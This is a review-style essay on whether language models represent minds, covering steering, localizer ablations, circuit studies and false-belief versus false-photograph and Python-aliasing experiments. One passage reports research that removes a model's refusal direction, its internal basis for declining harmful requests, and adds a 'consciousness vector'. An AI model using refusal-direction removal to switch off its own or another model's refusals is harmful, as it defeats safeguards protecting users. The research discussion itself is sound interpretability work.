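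Strong steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even when that direction is not the usual cause of the behaviour. *Social Priors* (2026) found that training models on descriptions of AI users affects how readily they trust and cooperate. To test whether emotion could explain this, the study extracted directions for six emotions from Qwen3-32B. The directions separated emotions about as well after the training (0.790 to 0.799 in 18 models) as before it (0.802), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strong steering along these directions could influence the models, but this did not explain the effect of the training.

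There is much less evidence that models represent desires and intentions. The negotiation experiments by Li, Shi and Deng provide some, but their probe may have computed people's desires itself instead of reading them from the model. Localizer experiments have included desire and moral intent, though mainly to see which units different social tasks share.

A stronger test would combine desire with belief. Suppose Anna wants coffee and wrongly believes it is in the red cup. Changing the model's representation of her desire from coffee to tea should make the model predict that she will reach where she thinks the tea is. It should also change the model's prediction of how pleased she will be to get coffee. Both effects together would show the kind of reuse that a social world model requires, because people's actions and feelings depend on what they want as well as what they believe.

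### Does a television have feelings?

Deciding whether something has a mind is different from working out what is in that mind. A reader who doesn't believe in ghosts can still say what the ghost in a story wants. A dog owner may be certain that the dog has feelings and still misread them. False-belief stories presuppose that Tom has a mind, and the questions about them cover only what is in it.

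Psychologists often treat anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing humanlike mental states to animals and objects, as related to theory of mind, and some regard it as theory of mind extended beyond people. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, examined this relationship in Llama-3-8B and two Gemma-2 models, all trained to follow instructions. The models rated from 0 to 10 how far various things have intentions, emotions, consciousness or free will. For example, they rated how far a television experiences emotions.

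Kim and colleagues changed the models in two ways. One was to remove an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The other was to add a "consciousness vector", the average difference between activations on text that affirms the model's consciousness and text that denies it. These are the average ratings, alongside those of 500 people in the United States:

| Rated for having a mind | People | Unchanged models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
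|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The averages combine very different ratings from different models. Unsteered Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost the same as people did, while the Gemma models rated them at about 3. Steering also brought the ratings for every category close to 7, so the steered models rated a television almost the same as a person. The vector may have made the models attribute minds more readily, or it may have just made them give ratings near 7. Asking steered models to rate physical properties, such as how durable a television is, would help show which explanation is right.

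Neither change had a statistically significant effect on theory-of-mind scores. After the refusal direction was removed, accuracy fell by 1.43 percentage points on MoToMQA, a test with 70 statements about beliefs, desires and other mental states, and rose by 0.17 points on 200 Hi-ToM questions. The reported *p*-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −6 to +3 points for MoToMQA and −2 to +2 points for Hi-ToM, so a moderate loss on MoToMQA remains possible. In an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), the Hi-ToM score fell by 4.17 points, which was close to significant (*p* = 0.063). Hi-ToM questions also rarely require deep nesting, so a steady score doesn't show that reasoning about nested beliefs remained intact.

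Kim and colleagues also compared directions in Llama before and after the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The angle between the directions for safety and for attributing minds widened from 100° to 110°, while the angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86°. They take this as evidence that social reasoning is mechanistically independent. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90° apart, so the 86° angle suggests only that theory of mind is largely unrelated to safety, and doesn't show how it relates to attributing minds. The theory-of-mind direction also came from comparing correct and incorrect answers, so it may partly represent correctness.

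The behavioural results show that a model can become much more willing to attribute feelings to a television without an obvious change in how well it reasons about people. Its ratings of human minds also barely changed, which makes this less surprising. Kim and colleagues report that in the models they tested at the start of the project, theory-of-mind scores fell when they suppressed claims of consciousness, but that this changed with newer releases. Training may therefore affect whether a model's willingness to attribute minds can change without changing its theory of mind. Stories in which a robot or dog misses a change in the world would test the connection more directly, since a model that becomes more willing to attribute a mind to a robot might also become more likely to predict the robot's actions from what the robot believes.

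## Do reasoning about minds and understanding speakers use the same parts of a model?

If the functional integration hypothesis is right, a model interprets Luca's ironic remark about the traffic with many of the same parts it uses to predict where Tom will look for his keys. Models that score well on one kind of task tend to score well on the other, but general ability could explain this correlation. A more direct test is to find the parts of a model that respond to stories about minds, disable them, and check whether the model also gets worse at understanding speakers. The method for finding these parts comes from brain imaging.

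### Localizers in the brain

A localizer is a set of target and control texts that volunteers read in a brain scanner. The target texts require the ability being studied, and the control texts are similar but do not require it. Brain regions that respond more strongly to the target texts are candidates for supporting that ability. Researchers look for these regions separately in each volunteer because their exact position varies from person to person.

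The usual localizer for theory of mind contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Ten stories of each kind are enough to identify a brain network where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline. The usual localizer for language contrasts sentences with strings of made-up words and identifies a different network, mostly in the left hemisphere.

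The brain's language network and theory-of-mind network do different things. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports that, in 43 people, the theory-of-mind network tracked material about people's thoughts in both stories and silent films, but tracked an explanatory text only weakly. People with damage confined to the language network often lose much of their language but can still reason about minds.

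Non-literal language seems to draw on both networks. Miriam Hauptman, Idan Blank and Evelina Fedorenko reached this conclusion in 2023 by combining many imaging studies, and Tsvilodub and colleagues cite their work as a human precedent for integration. *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues in non-literal forms* reports a more recent experiment in which non-literal speech produced stronger responses than literal speech in left frontal areas associated with language, and on both sides of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

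However, overlap in a brain scan is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Each point in a scan covers many neurons, so two abilities can share a region without sharing neurons. Overlap also occurs for ordinary sentences, not just for irony and metaphor. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, which analysed 561 imaging studies, found several regions that respond both to the meaning of ordinary sentences and to nonverbal reasoning about minds.

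The human evidence therefore suggests that reasoning about minds and understanding speakers are partly integrated. If a model were organized in the same way, removing its theory-of-mind units would make it worse at understanding both irony and false beliefs but leave its grammar intact.

### Ten stories are not enough

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied these localizers to language models. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and recorded the output of every layer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 units in all. They then set to zero the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. Models that had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" now produced gibberish, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen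 units made little or no difference.

Their results for theory of mind were much weaker. They selected units using the standard ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, then tested ten models on ToMi. Removing the selected units hurt performance more than removing random ones in only four of the models.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper. It used the same twenty stories on 11 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. On three theory-of-mind tests, removing the top 1% of units, the supposed theory-of-mind units, did not harm accuracy significantly more than removing random units or the least responsive ones. Removing units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic harmed theory-of-mind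 performance more than removing the supposed theory-of-mind units did.

The small number of stories may explain part of this failure. Even if the kind of story had no real effect on any unit, about 1% of units would show a difference at the 1% significance level by chance. That is as many units as the researchers selected, so with only ten stories of each kind, many of the selected units could have been chosen by chance.

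### Fourteen hundred new stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to fix this with far more material. They took stories from four brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new ones for each of 14 conditions. The resulting 1,400 stories form four localizer suites.

| Suite | Target questions | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | What someone falsely believes, or what someone wants | What an outdated notice shows, what a person or thing is like, or what physical cause explains an event |
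| CommunicativeIntent | Whether a remark is literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, when it is ironic or deceitful | The same question, when the remark is literal or meaningless |
| GameBeliefs | Why a player in a money game did something | What the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | Whether it was permissible to put someone in danger knowingly | Whether a decision that led to an accident was a good idea |

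In one GameBeliefs story, Nora has 20 euros to divide with Ben and means to offer him half, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro. Ben sees the offer, frowns and rejects it, which under the rules leaves them both with nothing. The target question is whether Ben believes that Nora is trying to cheat him or that a glitch reduced the offer. The control question is whether he will now have 1 euro or none. Both questions follow the same story text, so its names and events can't explain a difference in how a unit responds to them.

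### Choosing the units

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a *t*-test to measure how far each unit's average activation, just before the answer, differed between targets and controls. For unpaired stories, this is

*t* = (*x̄*_target − *x̄*_control) / √(*s*²_target / *n*_target + *s*²_control / *n*_control)

where *x̄* is the unit's average activation, *s*² its variance and *n* the number of stories. A large value means that the difference is large compared with the unit's usual variation from story to story.

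Their simple method pools a suite's targets and compares them with all its controls, which can pick out the wrong units. For example, a unit in LatentBeliefs might have an activation of 1 for any out-of-date record, whether a belief or a photograph, and 0 otherwise. False beliefs are half of the targets and outdated notices are a quarter of the controls, so the unit's average activation would be 0.5 on targets and 0.25 on controls. With 200 targets and 400 controls, *t* is about 6, far beyond what chance would produce, so the method would count this unit as responding to minds.

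The stricter method compares each kind of target with each kind of control, which takes eight tests for LatentBeliefs, and keeps the lowest result:

*m* = the smallest *t* over all pairs of one target kind and one control kind

The hypothetical unit would now fail the test, because it responds as strongly to outdated notices as to false beliefs, and less strongly to desires. The test uses what brain researchers call a minimum statistic.

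Tsvilodub and colleagues used eight localizers. Five used the simple method, one on each of the four suites and one on all four together. The other three used the stricter method, on LatentBeliefs, on CommunicativeIntent and on those two combined. They kept only units with statistically significant differences, and at most 1% of the model's units. They ranked units by the absolute size of the statistic, so some selected units may respond more to the controls than to the targets.

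They then set the selected units to zero and tested the model again. A layer's output is the residual stream, so zeroing one of its units deletes everything that this layer and the earlier ones have added to that coordinate. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing them can put a model in a state unlike any it normally enters. The model may then make mistakes even if the zeroed units had nothing to do with the task.

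For this reason, Tsvilodub and colleagues also zeroed, as a control, an equal number of units whose activations differed least between targets and controls. If the selected units matter for theory of mind in particular, zeroing them should do more harm than zeroing the control units.

### Six predictions

They carried out these ablations on 20 models from four families and tested each model on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets on which it normally beat chance. They also tested basic language with BLiMP and SNLI. According to the integration hypothesis, removing theory-of-mind units should harm both social abilities but spare basic language. These are the results over all models and localizers:

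| Prediction about removing theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It harms theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| It harms theory of mind more than the control ablation does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| It harms pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| It harms pragmatics more than the control ablation does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| It does not harm basic language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
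| It harms pragmatics more than basic language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The estimates are differences in log-odds, not percentage points. A fall of 0.25 in log-odds would lower a model's score on a theory-of-mind dataset from 60% to about 54%. The control ablation, which removes units that barely respond to the difference between targets and controls, would lower it to about 55.4%. The part of the effect specific to theory-of-mind units is therefore about 1.5 percentage points, and for pragmatics it is about 1.7. More than three quarters of the harm also occurs in the control ablation.

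Those margins are small but statistically credible, since their intervals exclude zero. The results for basic language are less clear. Tsvilodub and colleagues count the fifth prediction as a success because the interval includes zero, but it also includes a harm of 0.35, which is more than the estimated harm to pragmatics. The experiment included only two tests of basic language, so it can't show that this ability was unharmed.

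The sixth prediction failed by the researchers' own standard. They describe the result as mild evidence that the units matter more for pragmatics than for language in general. This is reasonable, since most of the interval is above zero, but the ablation may simply have made the models somewhat worse at reading.

### Two suites produced the effect

The margins vary widely between localizers, which the overall figures don't show. The table gives the estimated harm beyond that of the control ablation, except in the last column, which gives the total harm to basic language.

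| Localizer | Extra harm to theory of mind | Extra harm to pragmatics | Harm to basic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| LatentBeliefs, stricter | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| All four suites together | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, stricter | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
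| MoralIntent | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| CommunicativeIntent, stricter | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.03 |

Only GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs had the predicted effect. The overall margins of 0.06 and 0.07 are the averages of these columns, and both would be about 0.01 without GameBeliefs. GameBeliefs is also the only localizer whose ablation credibly harmed basic language, so the suite that contributed most to the result selected the least specific units. In the example about Nora and Ben, the target answers are thoughts and the control answers are sums of money. If that is typical, some of the selected units may respond to the kind of answer required.

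LatentBeliefs provides better evidence. Its units mattered more than the control units for both abilities, and there was no credible harm to basic language. With the stricter method, the margins over the control units were about half as large for theory of mind and two thirds as large for pragmatics. This could be because the simple method picked out some units for outdated records in general, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference between the two methods.

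The control ablations also raise doubts. Subtracting the extra harm from the total harm gives the control ablation's effect on theory of mind, which ranged from 0.07 for the simple LatentBeliefs localizer to 0.30 for MoralIntent. The effect evidently depends heavily on which supposedly irrelevant units researchers remove, and it varies by much more than the average margin of 0.06. Comparing each selection with many random sets of units would show how often a margin of that size arises by chance.

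### The irony that didn't matter

With the stricter method, removing the units identified with the CommunicativeIntent suite harmed performance on pragmatics credibly less than the control ablation did. The suite consists of irony and deceit, so it should have been the most useful one. Tsvilodub and colleagues call its failure puzzling.

The suite's question may explain this. The model always has to say whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the right answer is "deceitful" or "ironic" for every target but for no control. Because the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, units that only help produce those words would look like units for understanding speakers. This would fit their finding that the suite's units cluster in the last layers, close to the output. Removing units that help produce the word "ironic" need not affect a model's ability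 to choose what Luca meant from a list. MoralIntent could have a similar problem, because its targets and controls use different answer words.

MoralIntent also shows that units can reliably distinguish two kinds of story without mattering for the task. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly selected units using 90% of the stories and tested them on the rest. MoralIntent's units distinguished targets from controls in at least nine of ten rounds, among the best results of any localizer, but removing them did no more harm than the control ablation.

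To explain the uneven results, Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that different suites pick out different aspects of theory of mind. The two successful suites, GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, involve beliefs, percepts, desires and emotions, which the researchers argue may support both social abilities. They add that these suites involve the ATOMS categories that best predicted models' scores in their behavioural study. But the match is loose, because the best combination of categories in that study left out beliefs, which both suites test, and included intentions and non-literal communication, which CommunicativeIntent tests.

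### Boxes without minds

The ablations also harmed entity tracking, a task unrelated to minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested it in 13 of the models by asking what one of several boxes contained. In the main text, they report that removing the units found by LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics. In the appendix, they report that entity tracking suffered more than any other ability for most suites, including these two.

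The same models also solved analogies, such as finding the word that goes with "bird" as "jacket" goes with "clothing". For GameBeliefs, the ablations lowered analogy scores less than social scores, and for some other suites the analogy scores followed a different pattern. This counts against the idea that the ablations just disrupt any difficult task.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely on shared entity tracking in addition to shared social mechanisms. The claim about entity tracking fits the results well. A model needs to remember where Mia put the keys, and it needs to remember what the GPS showed to notice that Luca's remark doesn't fit the facts. But the ablations provide no separate evidence for shared social mechanisms, because removing units that only kept track of events would impair theory of mind, pragmatics and performance on the box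 task.

Removing up to 1% of a model's units is too crude to distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could first find which of those units respond to boxes and leave them in place. If removing the rest still hurt the model's performance on irony and false beliefs but not on boxes, that would be good evidence of a shared social mechanism. Tests with photographs and computer code address the same problem in a different way.

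Tsvilodub and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that their conclusions depend on whether the datasets measure the right abilities, that both kinds of task probably also rely on the same general skills, and that ablation gives only coarse insights. They call their evidence "suggestive" and recommend methods that trace the causal role of individual units.

### Looking at parameters and circuits

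*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity (2025)* identified small patterns of parameters that theory-of-mind performance is sensitive to. These patterns also affected how well models located information in a text and understood language in general, and the effects depended heavily on a model's architecture. A small part of a model can therefore matter for theory of mind without being specific to it. This is also the most cautious interpretation of the ablation results.

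Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits instead of removing units that respond to a contrast. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task even when everything outside it receives activations from an altered input. For example, the original input might begin "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and the altered one "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". Removing units can only show that they are necessary for a task, but a circuit must also be sufficient for it.

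One study compared five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. In five models, the circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but the circuits for different formal tasks didn't overlap especially much with one another either. Little overlap between circuits for irony and for false beliefs would therefore be poor evidence for specialization on its own, because even two grammar tasks can use largely different components.

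Hanna and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, measure this as

faithfulness = (score with the other task's circuit − score on the altered input) / (score of the whole model − score on the altered input)

A value of 1 means the borrowed circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. Using a measure like this, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, while circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. They did not compare pragmatics with theory of mind, but the same test could show whether a circuit used for reasoning about false beliefs also works for interpreting ironic remarks.

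### Forty-six tasks and no irony

The largest study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found that social reasoning uses partly separate components. It compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, nine physical reasoning, and nine social reasoning.

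Each task consisted of pairs of similar texts with different answers. In one pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels. Han and colleagues scored every neuron in the feed-forward networks:

score = (activation on the original text − activation on the altered text) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

This improves on a localizer, which uses only the difference in activation, because a neuron must also affect the answer to get a high score.

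For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Then, while the model did one task, they set the neurons selected for another task to the values those neurons would have on the altered text. This avoids the unnatural state that setting neurons to zero can cause. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were in different domains.

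The separation was weaker for social reasoning. Changing the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% and on tasks in other domains by 2.0%. The corresponding drop within formal reasoning was 32.0%. Some overlap among social tasks may also come from similar answers, because three of the nine tasks are about emotions. Han and colleagues show that similar wording in the prompts doesn't explain the overall pattern, but a separate comparison between the belief tasks and the emotion tasks would give better evidence about theory of mind.

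Even different domains share 3.0%, whereas two random selections of 0.1% would overlap by only about 0.05%. Social reasoning is therefore separate from arithmetic only in that it shares more with other social tasks.

These results support the integration hypothesis on a point that Tsvilodub and colleagues couldn't establish. They show that social reasoning depends less on the neurons that matter for grammar than on those that matter for other social tasks. But none of the nine social tasks involves irony, hints or implicature, so Han and colleagues' study doesn't test whether understanding speakers belongs to the same domain. If such tasks were added, the integration hypothesis would predict their overlap with the belief tasks to be well above the 3.0% typical across domains.

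### The case for each hypothesis

Defenders of integration can point out that, across the eight localizers, the estimated harms to theory of mind and pragmatics have a correlation of 0.96. LatentBeliefs supports their view especially well, because its stories contain no irony, hints or jokes, yet removing the units it picks out harms models' interpretation of speakers more than the control ablation does. Together with the human evidence and the partial separation of social reasoning in large models, these results make some sharing quite likely.

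But harm to basic language correlates just as strongly with harm to theory of mind (0.98), although it is only about half as large. Because the localizers overlap, both correlations are less informative than they would be with eight independent results. Still, we would expect this pattern if some ablations were simply more destructive than others and harder tasks suffered more.

Defenders of specialization can argue that nobody has shown the two abilities share anything they don't also share with unrelated tasks. The units found using ironic and deceitful remarks were not especially important for pragmatics or theory of mind, and the units found using false beliefs mattered at least as much for tasks about boxes. Hanna and colleagues also show that models can use different components for tasks that people would put in the same category.

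This is a good objection to the evidence for integration, but it is not evidence for specialization. To show that two abilities are separate, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. In a model, researchers would need to find one set of units whose removal impairs understanding of irony but not reasoning about false beliefs, and another whose removal does the opposite. None of these studies found such a pair. Tsvilodub and colleagues took all their suites from research on theory of mind, so they weren't looking for units that matter only for pragmatics.

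Integration requires sharing "at least in substantial part", but nobody has said how much that is. Unrelated tasks also share some neurons, so a comparison would be more useful than a threshold. If theory of mind and pragmatics are integrated, they should share more with each other than either shares with an equally difficult reading task that doesn't involve minds.

Kisako and colleagues suggest how to make such a comparison fair. They gave models the same arithmetic expression, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and asked for either the result or the expression spelled out in words. The models used different circuits for the two instructions, but similar circuits for calculations whether the numbers appeared as digits or as words. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on how the text looked.

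Researchers could do the same with Luca and Giulia by keeping the story fixed and asking what Luca means by his remark, when he thinks they will arrive, and how much time the GPS added to the journey. Integration predicts that the circuit for Luca's belief will interpret his remark much better than the circuit for the GPS question will. If the two circuits did equally well, the shared part would probably be whatever the model uses to follow the story.

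## Is the shared machinery about minds at all?

A mechanism that a model uses for both false beliefs and irony may also serve tasks unrelated to minds. The ablations by Tsvilodub and colleagues suggested this, because removing units that responded to stories about beliefs also made models worse at tracking the contents of boxes. Psychologists who study children have faced the same problem since the 1980s and usually approach it by comparing beliefs with photographs.

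### False photographs

Most three-year-olds fail the false-belief task. They may not understand minds well enough, or they may have trouble with any outdated representation of the world. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised the false-photograph task to separate these explanations, and described it in a doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989), and an article the following year. Someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the child has to say where the object is in the picture. A child who has trouble only with minds should find this easy.

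Preschoolers did no better on the photograph task than on the false-belief task, and simplifying the photograph task didn't help. Zaitchik concluded that preschoolers fail the false-belief task because they have a broader problem with representations.

Two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons, though. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave matched versions of both tasks to three- and four-year-olds. The tasks were again about equally hard, but success on one was not closely related to success on the other. The researchers attributed mistakes about photographs to confusion over whether the question was about the scene in the picture or the one in front of the child. Further evidence that the tasks differ is that autistic children often do badly on false-belief tests but well on tests with false photographs or drawings (Saxe, 2006, *The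 neuroscience of theory of mind*).

The name "false photograph" is also misleading. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* describes Julia, who sees an ice cream van heading for the lake and misses it turning off to the town hall, so she is wrong about where it is now. But if she photographs the van by a pond before it drives away, the outdated photograph still correctly shows where the van was when she took it. A sign that points the wrong way would be a closer match for a false belief, because it misrepresents the present.

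### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

In adults, brain scans do show a difference between the tasks. *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) presents average results from 63 people who read both kinds of story. Several brain regions were more active for false beliefs than for false photographs. Of these, the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, has attracted the most attention. Researchers usually interpret it as specialized for thinking about other people's thoughts.

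Mitchell disputes this in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, because the region also responds when people shift their attention after a misleading cue, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Other researchers replied that the peaks of activity for the two tasks are 6 to 10 millimetres apart, so the tasks may activate neighbouring regions. Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the contrast between beliefs and photographs measures working memory instead. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* notes that researchers have linked the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain to non-mental perspectives as well as mental ones.

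The human evidence therefore favours some specialization, but it is far from conclusive.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues made the same comparison inside a language model and added computer code. In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob, the owner, then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, so Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue. In another version she watches Bob move it, so she would go to Juniper Lane. In the matching photograph stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after the move. Two other sets of stories involve dyed hair and a library book.

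Each Python program creates a list called `a`, whose second item is R. It then creates `b` in one of two ways. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list, while `b = a` makes `b` another name, or alias, for the same list. Finally, the program changes the second item of `a` to S. The second item of `b` is still R if `b` is a copy, but it is now S if `b` is an alias. A copy therefore behaves like Alice's belief when she doesn't see the move, and an alias behaves like her belief when she does.

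Sahin and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in one of three ways:

| What differs | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is out of date | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) |
| The answer | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) |
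| Both | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) |

They copied the output of one attention head, at the last token, from one prompt's run into the other's. They then calculated a causal mediation score:

score = (*P* − *O*) after copying − (*P* − *O*) before copying

Here *O* is the logit of the original correct answer, and *P* is the logit of the answer the model should give if the head carries the property in question. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds over the other by about 2.7.

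The top row of the table tests whether a head signals that a belief is out of date or only carries the answer. If it signals an outdated belief, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was before the move that Alice saw. A head that only carried the answer could not have this effect, because "Elm" is the correct answer to both prompts.

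In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads with the clearest effect in this test were in layers 29–35. The heads that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36–46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.26. When both properties changed, the sum of the two patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with the heads' actual effects. Gemma-2-27B-it gave similar results. So the models seem to detect that a record no longer matches the world and then retrieve the appropriate answer, using largely different heads for the two steps.

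### The same heads for all three

Sahin and colleagues then compared the patterns for beliefs, photographs and code in the Qwen model. These are the correlations across all its heads, with negative scores set to zero:

| Tasks compared | Detecting divergence | Fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |

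Surprisingly, detecting an outdated belief looks more like detecting a copied list than like detecting an outdated photograph. The stories may explain this. Alice already has a belief when the truck moves, just as `b` already exists when the program changes `a`, and the question is whether the belief or the list changes too. An up-to-date photograph is taken after the move, so it never changes.

Even when the correlations are high, the tasks may rely on partly different heads. Most heads have little effect on any of the tasks, so a small number of strong heads largely determine the correlation. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in one pattern unexplained by the other. Some of this is probably noise, but some could come from heads that matter for beliefs and not for photographs.

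Sahin and colleagues tested this more directly by steering 22 heads that mattered for detecting outdated beliefs. For each head, they found the average difference between its outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts in one task. They scaled this direction to the usual size in another task and added it to the head's output there. On belief prompts, directions from photographs shifted the model towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. Directions from beliefs shifted it by 20.9 logits, and directions from code by 15.6. Adding the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

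| Steered task | Directions from beliefs | From photographs | From code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each row shows the effect as a percentage of what the task's own directions achieved. The top row is strong evidence that these 22 heads don't carry a belief-specific signal, because a signal taken from photographs works at least as well as one taken from beliefs. It is also evidence against a memorized template for false-belief stories, since the Python programs contain no story.

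The other rows show that sharing is only partial. On code, directions taken from other domains had less than half the effect of code's own directions. These heads must therefore carry some information specific to code as well as a common signal. The same could be true of beliefs, even though the common signal is enough to change the answer.

A shift in logits also doesn't show how many answers changed. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts from the residual stream after layer 41. On false-belief prompts, this shifted the model by 13.5 logits towards the wrong answer and made later heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Accuracy was still 94.2%, about the same as with a random direction (94.7%). Adding the difference to true-belief prompts had a larger effect, lowering accuracy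 from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random direction.

### Out of date, or just first?

In every belief and photograph story, the outdated answer is the first location mentioned. The heads might therefore signal "the first place" without representing that anything is out of date. Sahin and colleagues tested this with code, where they could put the correct answers for a copy and an alias at the same position in the prompt. The heads' effects were still 89–99% as large as when the positions differed. This is good evidence that the heads don't depend on position in code, but they might still depend on it in the stories.

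A further test with code helps show what the heads detect. If a program copies a list and then changes only its first item, the copy's second item still matches the original. When the question was about such an item, the heads' outputs depended more on whether the list was a copy than on whether the item differed. This evidence is tentative because the outputs also varied with the item's position.

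If the same is true of beliefs, the signal may mean that Alice's view of the world no longer updates, rather than that she is wrong about the truck. It should then appear as soon as she drives away, even if the truck never moves. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, the signal would be more useful for theory of mind, since people have their own view of the world even when that view is correct.

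### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

Beliefs and photographs are only two of the ways a text can describe something other than present reality. A cup that is blue now may be green in a painting or a dream, or may have been green yesterday. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these cases separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that they all involve one operation, in which a listener sets up a "mental space" and keeps track of what is true in it.

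In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested which of these descriptions fits language models. They had already found that a model stores a believed colour and a real colour in the same format and uses a separate router to select between them. They then trained a small part of the activations to select the alternative colour in one kind of context and tested it in the others. They used five kinds of context (beliefs, paintings, hypothetical situations, possibilities and the past) in three models with about 3 billion parameters.

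Parts trained on one kind of context and used on another changed the answer 79–92% of the time, compared with 28–38% for random parts of the same size. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, the averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon. A part trained on statements about the past even worked on statements about the future. Beliefs were no more separate from the other contexts than those contexts were from each other. Parts trained on paintings were the main exception and transferred less well.

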